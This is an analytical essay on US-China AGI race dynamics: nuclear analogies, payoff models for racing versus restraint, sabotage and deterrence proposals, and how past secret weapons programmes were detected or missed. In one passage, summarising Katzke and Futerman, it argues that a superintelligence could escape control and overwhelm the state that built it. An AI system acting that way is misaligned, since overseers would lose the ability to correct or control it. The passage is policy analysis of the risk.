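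The Moon race probably stayed peaceful because little was at stake. The Soviet Union lost prestige by coming second but became no easier to invade. Chessen and Martell disagree with the commission mainly about whether AGI would be similar. They reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and expect a general-purpose technology, valuable in many fields, that benefits a country most when used widely. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", and told Thompson that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. But according to Sheehan, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if America loses AI to China it is all over. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says the effect of AGI on the rivalry has received comparatively little rigorous study.

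A peaceful program could reduce tensions if coming second in AGI is tolerable, but so could several other arrangements. Calling the program peaceful will not reassure leaders on both sides if they believe that coming second is fatal. An Apollo-style project that reached AGI first would frighten Beijing about as much as a military one. Its openness would have the narrower benefit of letting Chinese analysts see how close it was to AGI.

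### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

In September 2026, Gibbons objected to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that underlies the proposal. People have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of it: who controls the technology, how safety works, and the talk of a Manhattan Project.

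Gibbons finds the comparison between command of nuclear weapons and control of AI partly useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. But the comparison breaks down over how the harm occurs, since nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A president who launches a missile kills people within the hour, whereas a model that a chief executive releases may harm nobody until other people use it, for example, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

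The Manhattan Project ended with a few bombs in government hands, whereas an AGI project would still have to decide what to release and to whom. The need for that decision counts against such a project, but a government that withheld its strongest model would remove much of the danger of misuse by the public. Critics of secrecy tend to overlook this benefit, and a declaration would have to leave room for models that a state acknowledges but does not release.

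In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) points to a different mismatch. He argues that private money drives the present race, and that the makers of the bomb had nothing like today's "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" behind them. Stopping the AI boom might well crash the stock market, which winding down the Manhattan Project would not have done. Tooze also distrusts historical analogies because they comfort people. Everyone knows that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war, so calling AI a new arms race hints that it will end the same way.

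Supporters of a national program can answer that they meant a state can organize a great technical effort when it has to, not that AI is like a bomb. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* notes that the scientists of the 1940s supplied the breakthroughs, while the Army built the secret cities and secured the facilities. It argues that AI companies could use similar help. Gladstone AI concluded from its interviews in 2025 that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory.

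The answer has some merit, but a state can give that sort of help without directing the work or hiding the site.

### Objections to secrecy, state direction and speed

A declaration would answer the objections that concern secrecy. These include the complaints about public suspicion, silenced scientists and unaccountable power, as well as the concern in the Cairo Review essay that closed development leaves other governments, including allies, unable to judge how near anyone is to AGI. All of these objections would be much weaker if the United States ran the program openly, under civilian management, and allowed foreign visitors. A pledge to keep the work civilian would also address the complaint about military leadership.

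Objections to state direction would still apply to an open government program. Such a program could bet too much on one technical approach, which is why Chessen and Martell want public money to support several. It could also concentrate power, though more visibly than a secret one would.

A declaration would hardly affect Tegmark's objection. He fears a system that nobody can control, and building it in public or in a private company would make it no safer unless the builders also slowed down. Lovely's objection also concerns speed, because it disputes the reason given for hurrying. A declaration might help indirectly with this objection by weakening Kuiken's case for racing based on suspicion, but it would not slow companies that are competing for customers.

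## How rival states respond to an announced or suspected crash program

A government that discovers or suspects a rival's AGI crash program can start its own, steal the rival's results, try to stop the work by sabotage or force, or wait and copy whatever the program produces. It will rarely know how far the program has got or what it is for, so its choice depends heavily on what it believes about both.

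Scholars of international relations explain the danger with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look to another like preparation for an attack. The second state arms in response, the first takes this as proof it was right to worry, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out this logic in 1978. Sarah Kreps, summarizing it in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the trouble starts when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones and so assume the worst. A state that expects its rival to keep growing stronger may then decide it is safer to strike now.

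Rival states could easily mistake security measures at a frontier AI company for a secret military project. If the US government guarded a company and stopped its staff from publishing, solely to protect the model weights from spies, analysts in Beijing would see much the same thing as if such a project had begun. Kreps points out that nuclear rivals could count each other's missiles, but outsiders cannot easily assess the datasets, private code and computing clusters behind progress in AI.

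Foreign analysts also read what Americans write. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991". An American may take this as a plan to defend democracy, but a Chinese general would remember that the Soviet Union's communist government collapsed that year.

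### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. They accept the assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument and try to show that anyone who holds them should fear a race. They focus on superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for racing. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case coming first would matter less.

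The argument that states would race to build superintelligence depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive as a sudden leap, since other states could match or interrupt gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not dictate terms to a country that can still destroy American cities. The second assumption is that governments are fairly rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

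The most direct danger of a crash program is war. If an American superintelligence would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Chinese leaders must treat the project as a threat to their survival and act before it succeeds. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centers and chip factories, gambling that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

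China could also steal the research, as the Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. If the American project had poor security, theft would let China keep pace and the American lead would disappear. Security good enough to prevent this would give China a stronger reason to attack, because it could not keep pace. Putting the work inside one heavily guarded site would also make the attack easier, since there would be only one place to hit.

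Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US project, and reject them all. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but they think this is unlikely given the energy, buildings and researchers it would need. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side had time for safety.

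A project that escaped attack could still lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for this, but they argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply that losing control would be both worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it. And the sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would leave engineers very little time to adapt their control methods to a much stronger system.

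A superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people enormous power within their own country. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, could stage a coup far more easily than anyone can today. Americans might therefore lose their democracy even if they won the race in order to protect it.

The argument about war is weak on timing, because a sudden leap would give a rival little warning. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, but that an unexpected breakthrough could catch it unawares. A rival that feared a leap would have to act on early signs, such as the construction of a huge data center, before it could know what the builders would achieve. This makes an attack less certain than Katzke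 and Futerman suggest, and a mistaken attack more likely.

The argument about democracy is persuasive for citizens but perhaps not for their leaders. Katzke and Futerman count a concentration of power as a loss to the state. But presidents decide whether to race, and one who expected to hold that power might count it as a gain.

### How the dangers change the value of racing

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. For each state, the outcome is worth 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above one half, meaning that the other state is more likely to hold back than to race.

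If the value of racing alone rises to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always more than the 4*p* from holding back. The state should therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

The version with the 5 is a prisoner's dilemma, and it represents the belief that AGI is a prize the winner can safely keep. A promise to hold back is then worthless, because each side would break it even if it trusted the other completely. The version with the 3 is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. It represents the belief that winning alone is better than losing but too dangerous to be worth more than mutual restraint, so each side wants to keep the promise as long as it thinks the other will.

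The three dangers (a war, an uncontrollable system or a coup) lower the value of racing alone, which turns the first belief into the second. Suppose an undisturbed victory is worth 5, any of these disasters is worth 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. The more likely a disaster is, the less a state has to trust its rival for holding back to make sense.

| Chance that a lone racer's victory ends in disaster | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
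|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 4 | Even certainty gives only a tie |
| 40% | 3 | More than 50% |
| 60% | 2 | More than 33% |
| 80% | 1 | More than 25% |

Katzke and Futerman choose payoffs that favor restraint much more strongly. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They infer that the checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still suffice. This follows from their payoffs, but a supporter of racing would reject those payoffs.

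Another of their examples is closer to how officials might think. American leaders are about to build a superintelligence and see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They see a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they stop, an outcome they consider equally bad. They go ahead, even though they know they are risking human extinction. If inspections or other evidence lowered the 20 percent to 5, the same leaders with the same values would stop. A rival's declaration could also change what a government expects, but only if the government believed it.

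*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) connects the two kinds of game to quantities that people can debate. In its model, two equal countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one reaches AGI first. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss that represents accidents, misuse and war. A country gains by accelerating if the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place, is greater than that loss.

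Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 60, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. Accelerating then gains the country 12, which is 30 percent of the 40-point difference between first and second place. If the shared danger lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers it by more, they can cooperate stably. If second place is worth nothing, the gain rises to 30, and the danger must be much greater to make restraint attractive. People who think that AGI will spread quickly to latecomers should therefore be easier to persuade to hold back than people who think the winner takes everything.

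In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Where the prize gives countries reason to race, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate forever if the other cheats once, but this threat works only if cheating is visible. Secret programs are therefore especially damaging, since a country that hides its acceleration improves its chance of winning and avoids the punishment. In the model, the temptation to break a promise also grows as AGI gets closer, which suggests that governments should make their promises early.

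Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Real governments may see them differently. Suppose American leaders value racing alone at 5 and Chinese leaders value it at 3. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would have preferred mutual restraint, but once they realize the Americans will race, they will race too, because racing is then worth 1 to them and holding back is worth 0. One government that believes in a safe and decisive victory is enough to start a race, even if the other has no great interest in AGI, as most specialists say of Beijing.

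### Sabotage

The states in these examples can only race or hold back, but a state that is losing might also try to sabotage the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, predicted that rivals would respond this way to one state's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The methods could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centers.

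Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed standoff named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each superpower would refrain from seeking an AI monopoly because it knew that the other would sabotage the attempt. Proponents presented MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. They thought governments were likely to threaten sabotage anyway, and so should make the threat clear and keep it from escalating. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended the idea against its critics six months after it was proposed.

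Some evidence for the prediction comes from war games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players who represent governments in one game sometimes take military action when they see themselves falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. The developers say this concern has grown over time. However, players face no real consequences for ordering a missile strike, and real leaders usually become more cautious when they contemplate war with a nuclear power.

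Data centers have become military targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it was not trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI. Military strikes for that purpose have been raised outside games, in an American proposal that would have Washington consider attacking Chinese data centers if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first.

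Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the game less stable. Repeating the game does too, although repetition helps cooperation under some conditions in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

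Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, doubts that the threat at the center of MAIM is believable. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that a state that feared attack might hurry to finish first, which is the opposite of what the threat is meant to achieve.

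The most serious problem is probably the lack of a clear threshold for retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear attack is a clear red line, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A research program has no such moment. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and to risk misreading what it sees.

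Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would depend on each side being ready to strike first.

These objections are strong against bombing but weaker against quiet sabotage. A state might corrupt a training run or bribe an engineer without hitting hundreds of targets. Sabotage would probably delay projects more often than stop them. It would also be a poor deterrent if it stayed secret, because the victims might blame an ordinary software fault and learn nothing about the risks of racing. Hendrycks and his coauthors are probably right that a rival would be tempted to interfere, but that temptation would not necessarily produce a stable balance.

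Mazarr disagrees with them about how superintelligence will arrive, as well as about tactics. He expects it to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If he is right, a rival would never reach a point where it had to strike or submit. Tegmark worries about a fast feedback loop between AI and AI research, which would make this gradual picture less reassuring.

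Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. This would limit what each state does to its rival's program without limiting its own program. The United States could keep the commitment while running a secret military AGI project, or forgo such projects while reserving the right to bomb a Chinese one.

A promise to declare data centers and a promise not to attack them would reinforce each other. A government that declares its data centers also shows its rivals what to target, so it will declare them more willingly if those rivals have promised not to attack. For the same reason, threatening sabotage encourages governments to hide them.

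### Ambiguity, concealment and reassurance

Kreps sees the murky period before AGI as the main danger and compares it with the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants to shorten the equivalent period for AI by moving quickly and openly. She also hopes that AGI could then help prevent wars by simulating for leaders how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

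The argument for shortening the period depends on openness rather than on that hope, which is speculative. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see test results, the amount of computing power in use and other signs of progress, even if the code stays private. A secret crash program would be fast but not open, so it would worsen the problem she describes. Her essay therefore supports declaring AI programs more than it supports accelerating them. She concedes that a country that opens up while its rival does not may be at a disadvantage.

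The urgency of the problem depends on when AGI arrives. In September 2025, Kreps estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If this pace continues, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have little time to learn how to interpret each other's actions.

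Karl Mueller counts concealment as a way to protect AI facilities and transparency as a way to reassure a rival. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he also includes the threat of retaliation, which works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. States therefore have to rely mainly on protection and reassurance against small attacks. The two conflict most over concealment, which protects facilities but reduces the transparency that reassures rivals.

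A rival that discovers one hidden facility will wonder how many others exist. In the first worked example above, Chinese leaders who put the chance of American restraint at 60 percent should hold back. If they then discover an undeclared data center and lower their estimate to 45 percent, they should race, even if the Americans hid the site only to protect it from missiles.

Mazarr's plan runs into the same difficulty. It combines public assurances with hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that no attack could destroy it. But scattering chips across unmarked buildings looks very much like running a secret project.

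Other kinds of protection cause less alarm. A government can harden buildings, keep spare capacity and improve its ability to identify attackers without hiding anything. Mueller notes that many such measures pose little or no threat to anyone else. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later built a strategy around resilience, which they distinguish from trying to win the race and from trying to slow it. A state that has promised to declare its programs can therefore insure itself better with spare data centers than with secret ones.

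How much this matters depends on whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume, thinks it could not. A state planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. The IAPS analysts also expect even a superintelligence to struggle with this. If they are right, coming second would be damaging but survivable, and neither a crash program nor an attack on one would make much sense.

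Leaders act on what they believe. Mueller notes that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they believed they had decisively lost the race to AGI. He therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. The US government could follow this advice more easily than American AI companies, which attract investors by promising that AGI will transform everything.

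### When openness calms a rival and when it alarms one

Openness corrects a rival's estimate of how far ahead the other side is. This can alarm a rival that had thought the two were even, or calm one that had feared something worse. For example, an inspection that found nothing remarkable could only reassure Kuiken, who assumes that China is hiding its best work.

The end of the missile gap shows both effects. American leaders were relieved to find that the Soviet lead was imaginary. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the American advantage public. Soviet leaders already knew they were behind, but now they knew that Washington and everyone else knew it too. A year later they were putting missiles in Cuba, partly to protect it from invasion and, many historians think, partly to make up for their weakness in long-range missiles.

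An AGI program that publicly demonstrated a breakthrough could have a similar effect. Gwern's *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China and demonstrated it in public. The demonstration would prove that AGI was possible, reveal something about how to build it and push Xi Jinping to start his own crash program. The United States would then have a year to attack the Chinese program, buy China off or watch it catch up. Gwern complains that supporters of racing rarely say which they would choose.

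Some countries may hold back even after learning that they are behind. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and put them to better use. For a government with that plan, holding back alone is not the worst outcome. If the value of that outcome in the worked example rises from 0 to 2, holding back is worth 2*p* + 2 and racing only 2*p* + 1, so the government should hold back whatever its rival does. News of an American lead would then mostly give it a reason to increase its spying.

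Openness can also alarm rivals if it reveals that a lagging country is catching up. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to others. A leading state that expected to lose its advantage within a year might be tempted to use it while it lasted. China would therefore have little reason to show American inspectors a laboratory that was about to overtake OpenAI.

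Revealing a large lead is most dangerous when the rival thinks the lead will soon be decisive and the rival still has time to act. Disclosing early, while the gap is small, is safer because the rival can spend more on research or open negotiations, then adjust again when the next report shows how the gap has changed. If a government waits until the gap is large, the rival's spies may discover it first. The rival would then learn both that it was far behind and that the other side had been hiding it.

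## How past secret megaprojects were detected or missed

A government considering a rival's promise not to run a secret project will want to know whether it would detect a violation. States have tried to hide projects of this size before, with mixed success. German physicists learned of the American atomic bomb from the radio, but Soviet spies had followed the work almost from the start. The Soviet Union hid a germ-weapons industry for about 15 years, but China's new missile silos became public knowledge within about a year of the first digging.

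### The Manhattan Project

The bomb project grew from little more than theory in 1942 to 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein takes that figure from a once-secret personnel report. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before August 1945. The total is far higher than the peak because of turnover; at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of US spending on the war.

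By the end of World War II, more people had left the Manhattan Project than still worked on it, but most of those who left knew too little to give much away. Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, had 75,000 residents and Hanford had 50,000, but neither appeared on maps, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* The government also hid the budget and told very few members of Congress. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the chief censor asked American editors in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing. That request could itself have made editors suspect a secret atomic project.

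*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that, despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy, its declassified internal history lists over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most leaks were careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

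### What Germany missed

German intelligence seems to have drawn no conclusions from these clues. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten of its nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante" had fooled the American government. Otto Hahn said that if the Americans really had a uranium bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret".

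In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein treats these conversations with caution because only an English translation survives, some of the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded, and Kurt Diebner, who had run a research group separate from Heisenberg's, hardly spoke.

A set of questions that Germany sent in February 1945 is better evidence. Germany sent them to a radio station that it believed its own agent was running, but the FBI controlled the station. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water and which laboratories handled large amounts of uranium. Heavy water was the wrong thing to ask about because the huge reactors already running at Hanford used graphite. None of the questions was about uranium enrichment, which employed tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from someone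 who wanted help building a reactor and had no idea that a bomb program existed.

German spy networks were badly compromised, as the radio station shows. German physicists were also so sure they led the world that they saw little reason to check.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took advantage of German ignorance. According to his biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, the Americans had caught some German agents by 1944, and Groves's security staff wanted to use them to report that the United States was doing no atomic work. Groves overruled his staff and sent a message naming a few university researchers who had nothing to do with the bomb, because he thought the Germans would find a small program more believable than none. A state that admits to a modest AI project could be using the same trick, so a partial declaration may be worth less than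 it appears.

### What the Soviet Union learned

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, worked out from the absence of published research that the Americans had a secret bomb program. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. While serving as an air force lieutenant, he looked for foreign responses to the discovery and found none. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that papers on uranium had vanished from foreign journals that used to print them regularly, and concluded that the work had become a military secret. He wrote to leading scientists and officials, and in 1942 to Stalin.

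Flyorov was right that American physicists were withholding their results. They had agreed to do so, and *Physical Review* printed many of the missing papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, only after the war (APS News, 2024). Physicists in Berlin could have noticed the same gap in the journals. At Farm Hall, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had carried no work on uranium fission since January 1940, but there is no sign that he or anyone else in Germany had drawn Flyorov's conclusion during the war.

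Flyorov's method revealed the existence and purpose of the program but nothing about its size, location or progress. It also works only in a field where scientists used to publish freely. AI companies already keep much of their work secret, so their silence would be weaker evidence of a secret program.

Flerov's letters may not have mattered much. Sergei Kaftanov, the Soviet official responsible for wartime science, later recalled them as an essential reason for starting a bomb program, but the museum's profile, *Georgy Flerov*, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives a different account in a 2018 interview for the same museum, saying that Stalin ordered research on a uranium bomb in September 1942 after receiving information about German work.

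By then Soviet spies had supplied much better evidence than Flyorov's. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee concluded that a bomb needed only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and might take two or three years to build. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, obtained the committee's report, and it reached Moscow in October, the month President Roosevelt approved further American work.

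Soviet leaders did nothing with the report for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might exist in three years was not urgent. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap, because the information from his British spies looked too good. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov read the report in late 1942, he saw at once that good physicists had written it.

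Later intelligence was far more detailed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, described the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets copied it for their first bomb. Soviet agents also reported the expected date of the first American test, though it was six days too early. But Holloway has found no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

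American officials did not know how much information they had lost to Soviet spies. The project's internal history, written in 1944, said that investigators had prevented the passing of any substantial information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) notes that until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. The FBI had learned about him from an informant in 1955, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but by then Seborer had already moved to the Soviet Union.

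Discovering a rival's crash program does not always lead a state to start its own. Soviet leaders knew about the American atomic bomb project for years and still kept theirs small. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima, when the world had seen that it worked.

### The first Soviet bomb

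The Soviet crash program was about as large as the American one. Holloway cites official figures from 1951 of over 600,000 people working on it, about half of them mining or searching for uranium. American officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but not how close it was to succeeding.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. The United States picked up signs of the test five days later, according to declassified records collected by Burr (2009). On 3 September an air force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and a Geiger counter in Alaska detected radioactivity on them. This was the American detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Chemists then analyzed the dust and found that it came from a plutonium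 bomb. On 9 September the head of the CIA sent President Truman a cautious report of "abnormal" contamination over the North Pacific. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

The Soviet test was detected within five days, but it came years before the CIA expected it. CIA analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, though they considered mid-1950 possible. They repeated the 1953 estimate in a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

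The CIA had some of the information it needed. Its agents had learned of a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany making pure calcium, which the Soviets used to produce uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates ignored this information. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the office as having cut itself off from almost everyone else in defense and foreign policy. Other intelligence officers did better. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the time, writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) that they tracked the Soviets' recruitment of German scientists for atomic work, and that their early results encouraged the air force to start watching for a test before anyone expected one.

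The air force was also lucky with the timing. The sampling flights became routine only in the spring of 1949. Kurchatov had planned to have a bomb in 1947, and if he had kept to that schedule, the Americans might well have missed the first test.

Americans had made the opposite mistake about Germany. Houghton, a historian of American atomic intelligence, notes that they believed the German project was well ahead of their own until they discovered in 1944 that it would not produce a bomb in time for the war. Within five years, they had underrated the next secret program. The dust on the filters could not have corrected this second mistake in time, because it could only reveal a bomb that had already exploded.

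### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on the weapons the treaty banned. Much of the expansion took place within Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medical products. It ran dozens of institutes and factories, and Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said it had more than 30,000 staff.

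Satellites could photograph the buildings of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, but the images gave little evidence of whether a factory was making weapons. Some of the factories did make medicines, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could go inside.

An accident nearly exposed the wider program. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

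Biopreparat had existed for more than 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the program from within. British and American experts visited several of the sites in January 1991. Without Pasechnik, they would not have known where to go or what to ask. They found equipment that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts denied everything. Alibek added much more detail about the program after he moved to the United States in 1992.

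### Iraq and Iran

Iraq hid a nuclear program from inspectors who were already in the country. It began a secret effort to enrich uranium after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, but they went only to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Iraqi scientists did some of the secret work in other buildings on the same site.

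Iraq enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that few analysts were looking for. The United States had used it at Oak Ridge and then abandoned it as inefficient. At Tarmiya, one of the main enrichment plants, Iraq buried the power cables and left out the security fence that an analyst would expect around a weapons site.

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. United Nations inspectors later found more than 20. They learned of Iraq's uranium enrichment magnets partly from an Iraqi engineer who defected after the war, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment program. It had worked on the program for about nine years, and exposing it required Iraq's defeat, a defector and inspectors with extraordinary powers.

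Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public sooner, roughly two years after construction began. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility there. Many observers suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information. Private analysts in Washington identified the site in commercial satellite images that December, and the head of the IAEA visited two months later. The plant had underground halls with room for about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

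Iran built its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence watched it for some time without saying so. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently because it realized others knew. Four days later, President Obama and his British and French counterparts announced it publicly.

Fordow's size suggested that it was meant for making weapons material. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to enrich uranium for about one bomb a year. Iran has always said the plant was peaceful. Natanz was harder to interpret, because a plant of its size could plausibly have made fuel for power stations.

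### Chinese missile silos

In June 2021 civilian researchers in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. Within weeks, another group found more than 100 at a second site. Both used pictures from Planet, a company whose satellites photograph nearly all the world's land every day. Workers had been digging for at most about a year. China had put an inflatable dome over each silo. The domes hid the digging but made the sites easy to spot, because few other projects would place a hundred identical domes at even intervals across empty desert.

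The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing for Good Authority, think the US military probably knew about the silos long before the civilian researchers did. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid public pressure for a tougher policy toward China. The discovery therefore shows how quickly a private group can find a large construction site, but not how long governments took to find this one.

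China may also have wanted others to see the silos. One theory is that it planned to put missiles in only some of them, so that an enemy would have to aim at all of them. If so, counting silos in satellite pictures could not reveal the number of missiles.

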